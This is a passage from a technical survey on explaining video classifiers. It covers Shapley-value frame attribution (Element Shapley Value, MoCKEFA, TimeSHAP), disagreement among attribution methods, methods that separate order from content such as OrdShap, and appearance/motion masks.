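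Retraining on the altered clips removes their mismatch with the training data. Li and colleagues trained new R(2+1)D networks on UCF-101 clips that kept only the pixels an explanation had marked, varying the share kept from 5% to 90%. Networks trained on the regions STEP marked were the most accurate, especially when only 5% or 10% of pixels were kept. This shows that the marked regions contain enough information to learn the classes, but a new network may use that information differently from the one under study.

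Networks that accept clips of any length avoid the need for replacements, because one can leave frames out altogether.

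## Dividing a class score among frames with Shapley values

The drop in a class score when a frame is removed depends on which other frames remain. If two frames hold the same evidence, removing either one may not change the score, even though removing both lowers it sharply. Shapley values account for this by averaging a frame's effect over every possible set of other frames. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a fair way to divide a reward among players who earned it together. For a video classifier, the players are the frames and the reward is the class score.

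### A worked example with three frames

Let v(S) be the class score when the network receives only the frames in the set S. The marginal contribution of frame i to S is the change in the score when that frame joins:

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)

Suppose a clip has three frames. With no frames at all, the score is 0. Frames 1, 2 and 3 score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1 on their own. Frames 1 and 2 together score 0.5, frames 1 and 3 score 0.6, frames 2 and 3 score 0.3, and all three score 0.9. One can build up the clip in six ways, adding one frame at a time:

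| Frames join in the order | Frame 1 adds | Frame 2 adds | Frame 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.367 | 0.267 | 0.267 |

The averages are the Shapley values, and apart from rounding they add up to 0.9. The order in which frames join does not change their order in the clip. Frame 1 comes before frame 3 whenever both are present, so these shares cannot show whether the order of events mattered. OrdShap, covered in the next section, addresses that.

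With many frames it is easier to sum over sets than over joining orders. For n frames, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all sets S without frame i, and |S| is the number of frames in S. The weight is the probability that exactly the frames in S have joined before frame i. With three frames, it is 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each single frame and 1/3 for the pair. Frame 1 therefore gets 0.1/3 + 0.3/6 + 0.5/6 + 0.6/3 = 0.367.

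Frames 2 and 3 have equal shares, which don't show that the two frames contribute differently. Frame 2 adds more to the class score on its own than frame 3, which adds only 0.1 alone but 0.5 once frame 1 is present. Most of frame 3's share therefore comes from its combination with frame 1.

Shapley values are the only division that meets four conditions, usually called axioms:

- The shares add up to the full score minus the score with no frames.
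- Two frames that always make the same difference get the same share.
- A frame that never makes a difference gets 0.
- If one adds two scores together, each frame's share of the total is the sum of its two separate shares.

These conditions specify how to divide the score, but not how to obtain v(S) when some frames are missing, and that choice can change every share. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes three common options: replacing the missing parts with a fixed reference, averaging the score over replacements drawn from other data, or averaging it over real examples that match the parts still present. The last two agree only if the parts are statistically independent, which video frames are not.

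### The Element Shapley Value

*Play Fair* (Price and Damen, 2020) removes frames without replacing them. Its Element Shapley Value uses the formula above, but the model receives a shorter sequence with the remaining frames in their original order. For example, removing frame 3 from a four-frame clip leaves frames 1, 2 and 4. When no frames remain, the score is the proportion of training videos that belong to the class.

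Computing Shapley values for frames requires a model that accepts any number of frames. Price and Damen explained two models, TSN (Temporal Segment Network) and TRN (Temporal Relational Network), neither of which is recurrent or 3D convolutional. Both compute features for each frame separately with an image network. TSN then averages over the frames, so it already works with any number of them. TRN relates several frames to each other in their original order, and Price and Damen had to replace that part with eight small classifiers, one for each input length from one to eight frames, which they trained on features from a published TRN.

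The rebuilt TRN scores a clip by averaging the scores of all its subsequences, with equal weight for each length. For three frames, it averages the scores of the single frames, averages the scores of the three pairs, and then takes the mean of those two averages and the score of the full triple.

A frame's features are the same in every subsequence, so the image network runs once per frame and only the small classifiers have to run for each subsequence. In a 3D convolutional network, the features for one frame depend on the neighbouring frames, so every subsequence would need a complete new pass.

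For 3D networks, Price and Damen propose dividing the score among clips instead of frames. These networks often process a long video as several clips and average the clip scores. Shapley values could show which clip contributed most, but not which frame within it.

The number of subsequences doubles with every extra frame, so a video of 49 frames would need about 10¹⁴ evaluations. Price and Damen cut this to about 49,000 by sampling. They start with single frames and extend each subsequence by one frame at a time, keeping a random selection at each length. They then compare the average score of the subsequences that contain a given frame with the average of those that do not.

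On 16-frame clips, where exact Shapley values are still feasible to compute, the approximate values had a correlation of 0.99 with the exact ones. The approximation used four rounds of sampling with at most 256 subsequences per length, which covered less than 19% of all subsequences. For TRN, a single round with up to 1,024 subsequences per length took 0.12 seconds, compared with 6.8 seconds for the exact calculation.

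### Supporting and distracting frames

Price and Damen applied the method to the validation videos of Something-Something V2, usually explaining the score of the true class. With eight frames per video, an average of about four lowered TRN's score. They call these frames distracting and the others supporting.

"Distracting" is a little misleading, because a frame can raise the class score on its own and still have a negative value. Suppose a model averages the scores of its frames, and two frames score 0.8 and 0.2. Together they score 0.5. If the score with no frames is 0, their Shapley values are 0.55 and −0.05. The weaker frame gets a negative value because it lowers the average when it is added to the stronger one. TSN averages in this way, and it had a much lower proportion of supporting frames than TRN. The rebuilt TRN also averages, but over subsequences, so some of its distracting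 frames may just have been weaker than the rest.

TRN kept its accuracy after losing six of its eight frames, provided that the frames with the lowest Shapley values were removed first. But choosing frames this way requires the true label, as Price and Damen acknowledge, and that can greatly inflate accuracy. If a model picks one of two labels at random for each frame, at least one of eight frames will favour the true label 99.6% of the time, so keeping the frame that best supports that label would make the model look almost perfect. TRN is far better than random, but the experiment shows only that most videos it can classify contain a pair of frames sufficient for the right answer. The method can't pick frames for a new video whose label is unknown.

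Removing the four lowest-ranked frames raised TRN's accuracy by 20% with Element Shapley Values, 8% with Grad-CAM and 7% with integrated gradients. The test particularly suits Shapley values because they average over this kind of removal.

The frames that mattered most varied by class. For "plugging something into something", they were the late frames, which rule out the similar class in which the person pulls the plug straight out again. For "moving something and something away from each other", they were the early frames. Across the dataset, frames in the middle of a clip had higher Shapley values on average than frames near the start or end.

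Most of a frame's Shapley value came from adding it to short subsequences, and its average contribution shrank as the subsequences got longer. Part of every frame's value comes from adding it to an empty sequence. That part does not depend on motion or order, because the frame is the model's only input.

One can explain a mistake by subtracting a frame's value for the predicted class from its value for the true class. A frame with values of 0.10 for the true class and 0.15 for the predicted class has a difference of −0.05, so it helped cause the mistake. In one video of a battery rolling across a surface, TRN predicted that someone was pulling an object from left to right. The early frames had higher values for the wrong label, while the frames that showed the battery rolling had higher values for the right one.

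### Shapley values for an unmodified 3D network

Wijayasingha (2026) objects in *MoCKEFA* that a model rebuilt to accept any input length, as in Price and Damen's approach, is not the original model. This objection does not affect Price and Damen's own results, since they used the rebuilt TRN for both the predictions and the explanations. But someone who retrains an existing fixed-length 3D network cannot assume that an explanation of the retrained network applies to the original.

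*MoCKEFA* leaves the network unchanged and fills the gaps by freezing. It also divides the score among groups of neighbouring frames instead of single frames. This helps with redundancy, which Price and Damen list as a limitation of their method. If three nearly identical frames together contribute 0.6, each gets 0.2 and ranks below a single frame that contributes 0.3. Scored as a group, the three frames would rank above it.

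The algorithm groups frames by how much the network's prediction weakens when one frame replaces the others. It measures this as the fall in the gap between the top logit and the average of the next three. Starting with frames 1 and 2, it tries replacing both with either one and keeps the replacement that causes the smaller fall. It then tries to add frame 3 to the group in the same way, and so on. When the fall exceeds a threshold, it closes the group and starts the next one.

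For a 3D residual network on UCF-101, the loosest threshold left an average of 3.7 groups per clip, and the predicted class stayed the same in 98% of videos. Computing exact Shapley values takes 16 evaluations for four groups, compared with 65,536 for 16 separate frames.

Wijayasingha tested the shares by removing groups of frames one at a time, starting with those ranked most important, and measuring the area under the class probability curve. A smaller area indicates a better ranking. The area was 0.638 for exact group shares, 0.681 for occlusion and 0.692 for Grad-CAM, compared with 0.690 for a random order. Shapley values computed for single frames and then averaged within each group gave 0.663.

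Grad-CAM was no better than chance here. The size of the gap is harder to interpret because the test again removes groups in much the same way as the share calculation does. The shares also describe a simplified clip, in which a few still frames are each held for a while, so motion within a group is lost before the calculation starts. This probably matters little for UCF-101, where the prediction rarely changed. On Something-Something V2, Wijayasingha used a transformer instead of a 3D network, and the predicted class changed in roughly one video in ten even with about six groups per clip.

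In *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, Pollard and Wray (2025) also applied Shapley values to six video-language models, which answer questions about a video. They treated both frames and words as players. In the three models that took 64 frames or more, a frame contributed much less on average than a word in the question or the answer options.

### TimeSHAP for recurrent networks

*TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) applies Shapley values to a recurrent network by replacing events anywhere in the sequence and running the network again from the beginning. Each replacement is an average event, whose features all have their mean values from the training data. Rerunning the network recomputes the hidden state, so earlier events can receive individual credit. If only the newest input were altered and the state left as it was, earlier events could receive no credit. Treating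 the whole state as one extra player would give them a single combined share.

Running the network again lets the gates change, so an event gets credit or blame for its effect on the memory of earlier events. In the earlier recurrent example, three frames add 4, 2 and 1 to the state, and frame 2 sets its own gate to 0, which erases frame 1. Suppose the replacement for any frame adds nothing and leaves the gate at 0.5. Each frame alone gives a final state of 1, and so do frames 1 and 2 together. The other two pairs and the full clip all give 2. The Shapley values for frames 1, 2 and 3 are therefore 0.5, 0.5 and 1. These match MambaLIFT's shares, whereas holding the gates fixed gave 0, 1 and 1.

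The calculation follows KernelSHAP, a general method that estimates Shapley values by fitting a linear model to the scores of altered inputs:

g(z) = w₀ + w₁·z₁ + … + wₘ·zₘ

Here zᵢ is 1 if event i is present and 0 if an average event has replaced it. The fitted wᵢ is the event's share, and w₀ is the score when every event is an average one. Each altered sequence counts in the fit with the weight

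π(z) = (m − 1) / [ C(m, k) · k · (m − k) ]

where k is the number of events present and C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k events from m. For 16 events, a sequence with one event present has a weight of 0.0625, while a sequence with eight has a weight of about 0.00002. Sequences with almost everything present or almost everything replaced therefore matter most. For video, the latter would be the inputs least like the training data, with the out-of-distribution problem that the previous section described.

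Bento and colleagues worked on bank fraud, not video. Their network used a gated recurrent unit, a simpler relative of the LSTM, to flag account takeovers from sequences of logins, transactions and changes to account settings. The median sequence they examined had about 139 events, which gives around 2¹³⁹ possible sets of events, and they had enough compute to evaluate 32,000 of them.

They therefore group old events into one player. The algorithm splits the sequence into an older and a newer part and computes the exact Shapley value of the older part, which takes only four evaluations:

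w(old) = ½·[v(old) − v(none)] + ½·[v(all) − v(new)]

The algorithm starts with a split just before the newest event and moves the split back one event at a time. As soon as the absolute Shapley value of the older part falls below a tolerance, it groups all events before the split into a single player. Suppose the older part alone scores 0.02, the newer part alone 0.78, the whole sequence 0.80 and a sequence of average events 0. The older part's Shapley value is then 0.02, which is below the tolerance of 0.025 that Bento and colleagues chose, so the algorithm groups those events.

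With this tolerance, the median length fell from about 139 players to 14. The proportion of sequences short enough for an exact calculation rose from 10% to 58%. The values also became more stable, though they were still very noisy. Their standard deviation over ten runs fell from 1.71 to 0.98 times the mean.

Grouping can also hide important events. If one old event adds 0.2 and another subtracts 0.2, their combined value may be near 0, and the algorithm may merge them into a single player. The algorithm also assumes that old events rarely matter. This is reasonable for a bank account with hundreds of past logins, but much less safe for a video of someone opening a jar, where the early frames show that the jar was shut.

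On average, the newest event accounted for 41% of the score, so more than half came from earlier events through the hidden state. In one sequence of 286 events with a score of 0.84, the newest event, a transaction, contributed only 0.001. The largest share, 0.48, came from a change in the account settings four events earlier. A login and then a series of transactions followed, which is a common pattern in stolen accounts. The network had apparently detected the fraud before the last transaction.

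When Bento and colleagues divided the score among features instead of events, the client's age received a surprisingly large share. A later audit confirmed that the network raised more false alarms for older clients.

TimeSHAP should work on recurrent video networks with little change. With 16 frames per clip, exact Shapley values can be computed for a small network, and grouping may be unnecessary. An average frame would be a poor replacement, though, for the same reasons as a blank one. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Irregular Temporal Classification of Multidrug Resistance Acquisition* (2024) extends TimeSHAP to explain the prediction after every time step, using only the steps up to that point. For a video network that updates its class scores as it processes frames, this could show when a frame started to affect the scores and whether later frames cancelled that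 effect.

### When attribution methods disagree

Even in the three-frame example, three ways of ranking the frames disagree. Removing one frame from the full clip lowers the score by 0.6 for frame 1, 0.4 for frame 3 and 0.3 for frame 2. When each frame is scored on its own, frame 2 ranks first and the other two tie. The Shapley values rank frame 1 first, with frames 2 and 3 equal. All three rankings are correctly calculated from the same eight scores.

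The differences can be large with real networks. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared six explanation methods on several kinds of model, including an LSTM that sorted news articles by topic. On the LSTM, the rank correlation between KernelSHAP and the other methods was only 0.2 to 0.4. For most pairs of methods, fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words had the same rank in both explanations. Of 25 data scientists interviewed for the study, 21 had often run into such disagreements in their work.

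The size of the units also affects how well methods agree. On an image classifier, KernelSHAP and LIME, another method that fits a linear model to altered inputs, had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both scored the same large regions. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, scored individual pixels and had a correlation of 0.001. Methods may therefore agree better on whole frames than on pixels.

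The axioms also don't guarantee the best result in practice. Gaya-Morey, Buades-Rubio and colleagues (2024) adapted six methods to video in *REVEX* and tested them on three networks. LIME did better on insertion and deletion than the other methods, including KernelSHAP. Sampling noise may partly explain KernelSHAP's weaker results, since it estimated the shares of about 200 regions from only 1,000 altered clips, less than half the number its standard implementation would have used.

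*Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only if both make the same choices, such as how to replace missing parts, because otherwise the disagreement reflects those choices. This is good advice for comparing two explanations of one prediction, but it is slightly too strict, because methods that make different choices can still be informative when run on more than one model. Price and Damen ran the same methods on both of their models, so the methods differed in the same way each time, yet they agreed less on TRN than on TSN. Element Shapley Values had a correlation with Grad-CAM of 0.56 for TRN and 0.89 for TSN, and with integrated gradients of 0.60 and 0.85.

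The likely reason is that TSN mostly averages its results for separate frames, so there is little joint credit to divide. TRN relates frames to each other, and the methods divide that joint credit differently. In a video of someone closing a cupboard, the Shapley values for TRN marked both the frame with the open door and the frame in which it had just closed, while Grad-CAM and integrated gradients marked only the open door. A low correlation between methods can thus suggest that a network combines frames, although it may combine their content without using their order.

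## Separating the effect of order from the effect of content

In the jar example, removing frames was enough to distinguish the content model from the order model because the content model gave a single picture a score of 0.5. But no test that only removes frames can distinguish a slightly different pair of models. Suppose a clip consists of two events, A and B. The order model gives a class score of 1 if A comes before B, and 0 otherwise. The any-order model gives 1 if both events occur, in either order.

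| Input | Order model | Any-order model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| A alone | 0 | 0 |
| B alone | 0 | 0 |
| A then B | 1 | 1 |
| B then A | 0 | 1 |

If the events keep their order, the Shapley values for the clip "A then B" depend only on the first four rows. A contributes 0 if it is added first and 1 if it is added second, so its value is 0.5. B's value is also 0.5, so both models get the same explanation.

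Occlusion, insertion and deletion curves, and searches for sufficient frames also have this problem, because they use inputs that omit some events and keep the rest in order. The two models differ only on the clip "B then A", so no calculation on their scores for these inputs can separate them. Freezing doesn't help either, since "A, A" and "B, B" score 0 under both models. Gradients and relevance propagation also use the network's internal values, so this proof does not cover them, but they still explain the clip in only one order.

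One simple way to split the score is to average it over all orders and attribute that average to content:

content part = average score over all orders

order part = score of the real clip − content part

For "A then B", the order model has a content part of 0.5 and an order part of 0.5, while the any-order model has a content part of 1 and an order part of 0. For "B then A", the order model's content part is still 0.5, but its order part is −0.5 because the same events came in the wrong order.

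### Treating order as a separate player

This split is only one possible convention. Lu and Datta (2022) use another, developed for text, in *Order-sensitive Shapley Values for Evaluating Conceptual Soundness of NLP Models*. They treat a sequence of n words as a game with 2n players. Each word has one player for being present and another for being in its original position. If the second player is missing, the word moves to a random position.

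The method has two versions. Suppose the sequence is a, b, c, d, and only the order players for a and b are present. In the absolute version, a and b stay in the first two positions while c and d shuffle. In the relative version, a and b can also move along the sequence together, as in c, a, b, d.

On the clip "A then B", both versions give the any-order model 1 for content and 0 for order. For the order model, the relative version gives 0.75 for content and 0.25 for order. Getting the order right raises the score from 0.5 to 1 only if both events are present, so the increase is split between the two event players and the two order players. The absolute version gives order only 0.08, because fixing one event's position in a two-event clip also fixes the other's.

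The order model's order part is therefore 0.5, 0.25 or 0.08, depending on the convention. All three conventions correctly show that order matters to this model and not to the other, but a claim that order accounts for a quarter of a score means little unless it states the convention used.

The problem also occurs in trained recurrent networks. Lu and Datta trained three LSTMs on sequences of eight symbols, each to detect a different pattern: two equal symbols at the start, two equal neighbours anywhere, or any repeated symbol. They then tested 1,000 sequences that began with two equal symbols, and all three networks classified them correctly. Ordinary Shapley values were identical for the three networks and assigned all the credit to the first two symbols.

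In the absolute version, the order players showed that the positions of the first two symbols mattered for the first two networks but not for the third. Comparing the absolute and relative versions separated the first two networks. The versions gave similar results for the network that detected equal neighbours anywhere. For the one that checked only the start, the relative version spread the order credit over all eight positions, because moving any symbol could push the pair away from the start.

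Another of their experiments shows that a model can do well on reordered inputs without learning order. The task was to decide whether one sentence implies another. "The doctors visited the lawyers" does not imply "The lawyers visited the doctors", but a standard language model tended to predict that it did. Training on additional sentence pairs with inverted word order raised accuracy on this sentence pattern to 100%, but the credit assigned to word order did not change. The model had mostly learned to answer "no" when the words overlapped. Its accuracy on pairs of identical sentences, where the right answer is "yes", fell from 100% to 64% after the extra training. A video network trained on reversed clips might learn a similar shortcut.

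### OrdShap

Hill, Hill and colleagues (2025) present *OrdShap* as the first method to separate the importance of a feature's value from that of its position, although Lu and Datta had already done this for text. OrdShap builds on a branch of game theory in which a group's payoff depends on the order of its members. *Game-theoretic Network Centrality* (2018) notes that such a game reduces to an ordinary one if each group's payoff is the same in every order, as it is in the any-order model.

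OrdShap places event i at position ℓ, arranges the other events in every possible order, and averages the ordinary Shapley value of i over those arrangements. The result is γ(i, ℓ), the importance of event i at position ℓ. Two summaries follow from these values:

VI(i) = average of γ(i, ℓ) over all positions ℓ

PI(i) = slope of the straight line that best fits γ(i, ℓ) against ℓ

VI stands for value importance and PI for position importance. A positive PI means that the event raises the score more when it comes later. For the two models, the definitions give these values:

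| Model | Event | γ at position 1 | γ at position 2 | VI | PI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order model | A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| Order model | B | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | +0.5 |
| Any-order model | A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Any-order model | B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The VI values add up to 0.5 for the order model and 1 for the any-order model, which equal their content parts. PI is a slope, not the order part, and here the two slopes add up to 0. Each event's order part is its ordinary Shapley value minus its VI. For the order model, this is 0.25 for each event, or 0.5 in total.

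VI and PI are also the same for "A then B" and "B then A", because both clips produce the same set of rearrangements. They describe how the model treats these events in general. Only the γ values at the events' actual positions are specific to the clip, and for both events these are 0.5 in "A then B" and 0 in "B then A".

An example from the paper shows why the other orders are worth examining. Someone draws three hats, a bag and two right-hand gloves, in that sequence. A hat is worth 3 if it comes after the bag and nothing otherwise, and gloves count only in left-right pairs. The sequence scores 0, and so does every part of it, so all ordinary Shapley values are 0. By the definitions above, each hat has a VI of 0.75 and a PI of +0.3, while the bag has 2.25 and −0.9. The hats and the bag could have raised the score, but they came in the wrong order. (The paper's text calls the slope for the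 hats negative at one point, which contradicts its own definition.)

### Position is not the same as order

OrdShap cannot distinguish the order model from a third model that adds 0.5 if A is in position 1 and 0.5 if B is in position 2, without comparing their positions. The two models have the same γ values, and therefore the same VI and PI. Showing A alone in position 1 separates them, because the third model outputs 0.5 and the order model outputs 0.

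In recurrent networks, fading can cause the same confusion. If the state halves at every step and two frames add 4 and 2, the final state is 4 when the larger addition comes first and 5 when it comes second. Both frames get a positive PI because later frames count more. In the order model, by contrast, two events that both help have slopes of opposite sign. The third model also has this pattern, so opposite signs do not prove that the network compared the events.

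Hill and colleagues tested the method on 200 artificial sequences of ten symbols. Some symbols had a fixed value, some had a value that grew with their position, and some had both. Together, VI and PI separated all seven types of symbol, while the other methods mixed them up. No symbol's value depended on what came before it, so the experiment tested sensitivity to position, not to the order of events.

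### Cost and results on real data

An exact calculation needs every subset in every order. For eight frames, that is 256 × 40,320, or about 10 million inputs. Hill and colleagues therefore offer two approximations. The slower one samples random orders and subsets for each feature and estimates the full table of γ values. The faster one fits a linear model to the scores of altered inputs:

g = w₀ + Σᵢ [αᵢ + βᵢ·(position of i − average position)]

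where the sum runs over the features that are present. The α values estimate VI and the β values estimate PI.

This fit leaves out inputs with every feature present. In the two-event order model, order has an effect only in those inputs, so the fit would give both events a PI of 0. In longer sequences, incomplete inputs can still contain both events of a pair, but the fit may underestimate an effect that occurs only when nearly every event is present.

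The faster version took 5 to 29 seconds per example on hospital records and 55 seconds on film reviews, using one graphics processor. The slower version took 9 to 41 minutes. KernelSHAP, which ignores order, took less than 2 seconds.

For the hospital records, the models predicted death or a stay of at least three days from a sequence of tests and treatments. To test PI, Hill and colleagues moved features with a negative PI to the start and those with a positive PI to the end, beginning with the largest values, and tracked the probability of the original prediction. PI had the largest area under the resulting probability curve of any method on all five tasks. For deaths in one hospital dataset, the area was 0.963, against 0.792 for the next best method. On film reviews, where sentence order hardly mattered, the areas were 0.883 and 0.874.

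The other methods do not indicate which way to move a feature, so the test suits PI by design. VI had a smaller advantage. It scored best on every task when the researchers kept only the top-ranked features and shuffled them, but its lead was usually smaller than the standard error. All the models tested were transformers that processed text or medical codes.

In one example, KernelSHAP ranked a bedside glucose test as important to a prediction of how long a hospital stay would last. OrdShap attributed most of that importance to the test's position, since a test late in the sequence indicated a longer stay. A frame attribution for video could likewise make a frame's content seem important when only its timing mattered.

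### What happens to motion when frames move

Applying OrdShap directly to video frames would confuse the effect of order with the effect of motion. A medical code means much the same wherever it appears in a sequence, but the motion at a frame depends on the neighbouring frames. When 16 frames are randomly shuffled, on average only about one of the 15 original pairs of neighbours stays together in the same order. For a pixel whose brightness rose from 1 to 5 over five frames, the earlier motion filter gave 2 each time, but if the frames are reordered as 3, 1, 5, 2, 4, it gives 2, 1 and −1.

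A network might recognise waving only from changes between neighbouring frames. Its score would fall for nearly every shuffled clip, so its order part would be large even though the order of longer events made no difference.

Moving whole events would keep most of the motion. This means cutting the clip into stretches that each contain one event and treating each stretch as a single player. Four events have 24 orders and 16 subsets, so even an exact calculation needs at most 384 inputs. OrdShap's option for grouping features does not do this, because it gives all the features in a group, such as one hospital visit, the same position but still shuffles them individually.

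Each rearrangement also creates new joins, and in a short clip these can affect everything the network computes. If a 3D network has a temporal receptive field of 11 frames, a 16-frame clip has six complete windows, and swapping two 8-frame events puts the join in all six. With two 60-frame events, only 10 of 110 windows contain it. To check whether a drop in the score comes from the join, one could keep the events in their original order and remove a few frames between them, which creates a similar jump.

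Events can also have visible effects that last, as when a glass stays full after someone pours water into it. Moving the pouring to the end of the clip makes the glass appear full at first, then suddenly empty where the two segments join. A network might react to this impossible change without having compared the two events. Swapping works best when neither event affects the objects in the other, such as tapping a box and then lifting a cup.

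Combining swaps with reversal separates the order of events from the direction of motion within them. For two events, this takes four clips:

| | Original order of events | Events swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Each event plays forwards | Original clip | Events swapped as whole blocks |
| Each event plays backwards | Each event reversed in its place | Whole clip reversed |

Suppose the scores are 0.9 and 0.8 in the first row, and 0.3 and 0.2 in the second. Reversing the motion lowers the score by 0.6, while swapping the events lowers it by only 0.1. Reversing the whole clip lowers it by 0.7, but we couldn't tell from that figure alone that most of the drop came from motion. If the two effects did not add up like this, the direction of motion would matter more in one order of events than in the other.

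### Separate masks for appearance and motion

Vasu and colleagues made the most direct recent attempt to separate the effect of what appears in a video from the effect of when it appears. Their method uses two masks, one for appearance and one for motion, to explain a trained classifier without changing it. On kitchen videos, the classifiers predicted a noun for the object and a verb for the action. For "put down plate", the appearance mask should show where the plate is, and the motion mask should show when the hand puts it down.

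The appearance mask Mₐ has a value between 0 and 1 for each position in each frame and blends the sharp image with a heavily blurred one. The motion mask Mₘ has one value per frame. After the blurring, frames with a motion value of 0.5 or less become copies of the nearest frame above 0.5.

Choosing a frame to copy is an all-or-nothing decision, which gives gradient descent no slope to follow. The method therefore makes the real choice when it runs the network, but computes the gradient as if it had used a weighted mixture of frames. Over 500 steps, it minimises

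L = −log p(noun) − log p(verb) + size penalties + smoothness penalty + λ·mean[Mₐ·(1 − Mₘ)]

The size penalties apply only above a chosen limit, so a mask can be smaller if less evidence is enough. STEP, by contrast, also penalises masks smaller than their target size.

The last term, the separation penalty, discourages the appearance mask from marking anything in frames that the motion mask drops. If the motion mask drops frame 4, for example, the network never receives the original frame 4, so marks there can't affect the prediction. The penalty's weight is the most influential setting. When it was very low on Something-Something V2, the motion mask collapsed, and the network had almost no confidence whether the marked evidence was removed or kept.

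Vasu and colleagues tested the method on two networks: TSM, which extends an image network by passing some features between neighbouring frames, and TimeSformer, a video transformer. Neither is a 3D convolutional or recurrent network. They ran insertion and deletion tests separately for each mask, tracking the noun's probability for the appearance mask and the verb's probability for the motion mask. The table shows results on TSM for their method and for a version of STEP that also has a mask over frames. EGTEA Gaze+ and EPIC-Kitchens-55 are the kitchen datasets. Lower scores are better for deletion, and higher scores are better for insertion.

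| Dataset | Method | Motion deletion | Motion insertion | Appearance deletion | Appearance insertion | Frames kept | Pixels kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EGTEA Gaze+ | Two masks | 0.25 | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.75 | 38% | 12% |
| EGTEA Gaze+ | STEP with frame mask | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 82% | 61% |
| EPIC-Kitchens-55 | Two masks | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 25% | 10% |
| EPIC-Kitchens-55 | STEP with frame mask | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 90% | 70% |
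| Something-Something V2 | Two masks | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 22% | 23% |
| Something-Something V2 | STEP with frame mask | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.36 | 87% | 79% |

The two masks did much better on deletion and worse on insertion. With TimeSformer, both masks had the lowest deletion scores on all three datasets.

Some of the advantage on motion deletion may come from blurring. The test starts from a clip that the appearance mask has blurred, and the separation penalty leaves the dropped frames mostly blurred. When the test freezes the kept frames, it can replace them with copies of the blurred dropped frames, which removes content as well as motion. On EGTEA Gaze+, adding the penalty reduced the motion deletion score from 0.48 to 0.08. Repeating the test on a sharp clip would show how much of the drop depends on motion.

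Insertion tends to favour large masks. If a small mask contains all the evidence, its curve stops rising once those pixels are restored, while a larger mask's curve can keep rising. Vasu and colleagues proved this under idealised conditions and checked it with artificial masks of controlled quality. Making a mask 12 times larger raised its insertion score by 16% to 61% and lowered its deletion score by only 9% to 12%.

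But mask size cannot explain the weakest result. On Something-Something V2, the dataset where time matters most, keeping only the frames marked by the motion mask preserved TSM's prediction in 13% of clips, compared with at least 98% on the kitchen datasets. The network needed the marked frames, but they were rarely enough to preserve its prediction on Something-Something V2.

### How separate the two masks are

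The noun should shape the appearance mask and the verb should shape the motion mask, but nothing in the method enforces this. Vasu and colleagues measured the separation by dividing, for each mask, the strength of the gradient from the wrong output by the strength of the gradient from the right one. A ratio of 0 would mean perfect separation. On 200 EGTEA Gaze+ clips, the median ratio was 0.85 for the appearance mask and 1.23 for the motion mask. In a typical clip, the motion mask therefore received a stronger gradient from the noun than from the verb.

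These ratios describe the end of the search, when the intended gradient may already be small, so they do not show which output shaped the mask earlier. Having two outputs helped somewhat. When the researchers merged the noun and verb objectives into one, motion deletion worsened from 0.234 to 0.285 and the motion mask grew from about 27% to 36% of frames.

On Something-Something V2, the classifiers have only one output, and the method steers the motion mask towards optical flow. The correlation between the mask and the flow was 0.37 on 50 test clips. Without the steering, it was −0.21, so the frames that best supported the prediction tended to have less movement. Part of the explanation therefore reflects movement in the video rather than the network's use of it.

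The method can still reveal likely shortcuts. In five clips that TSM labelled "wash", the motion mask kept an average of 0.8 frames out of eight, while the network stayed about 90% confident. The network may have recognised washing from the sink and the running water. Vasu and colleagues suggest checking this by replacing every frame with the single most important one.

### Why a motion mask does not isolate order

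The two models from the start of this section would get the same motion mask. If the clip "A then B" has one frame per event, both models score it 1 with both frames kept and 0 with either dropped, since the clip then becomes "A, A" or "B, B", so both masks must keep both frames. The any-order model needs the second frame only for its content, but the method would count that frame as evidence of motion.

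Freezing a frame removes its content, its contribution to motion and its place in the order of events, so a frame can stay in the mask because of any of the three. The mask for the waving network would also include several frames, even though that network depends only on motion between neighbouring frames.

The subtraction method of Hiley and colleagues has the same limitation. Still clips of either event score 0, so the method would classify the whole score as temporal under both models.

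Order is harder to separate from content when direction matters, because the order of neighbouring frames determines a movement's direction. To recognise "left to right", the network may need only the direction of motion. In a clip where someone opens a jar and later closes it, each movement has its own direction, but knowing those directions doesn't establish which movement came first. A motion mask could mark both movements without showing their order.

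### Building the separation into the classifier

DANCE (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025, *Disentangled Concepts Speak Louder Than Words*) trains a new classifier whose inputs have separate meanings, instead of searching for masks. It keeps a pretrained video transformer fixed and adds a layer that scores three kinds of concept: body movements, objects and scenes. A linear classifier then predicts the action from these scores alone, so a concept's contribution to a class's logit is its score times its weight for that class. If "lifting" scores 2 and has a weight of 0.4 for "bench press", it contributes 0.8 to the "bench press" logit.

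To find the movement concepts, the researchers took short clips from the training videos, extracted the positions of the person's joints in each frame, and grouped similar sequences of positions. They used a language model to generate objects and scenes for each action, and a model that matches videos with text to estimate which of them appeared in each video.

Users see a moving stick figure instead of a heat map. In a user study, more than 70% of responses preferred these explanations to each of three alternatives. Participants rated how well the movement concepts matched the videos at 4.3 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.3 for movements a language model described in words. These ratings show that people found the explanations clear, but not whether the explanations faithfully reflect how the model makes its predictions.

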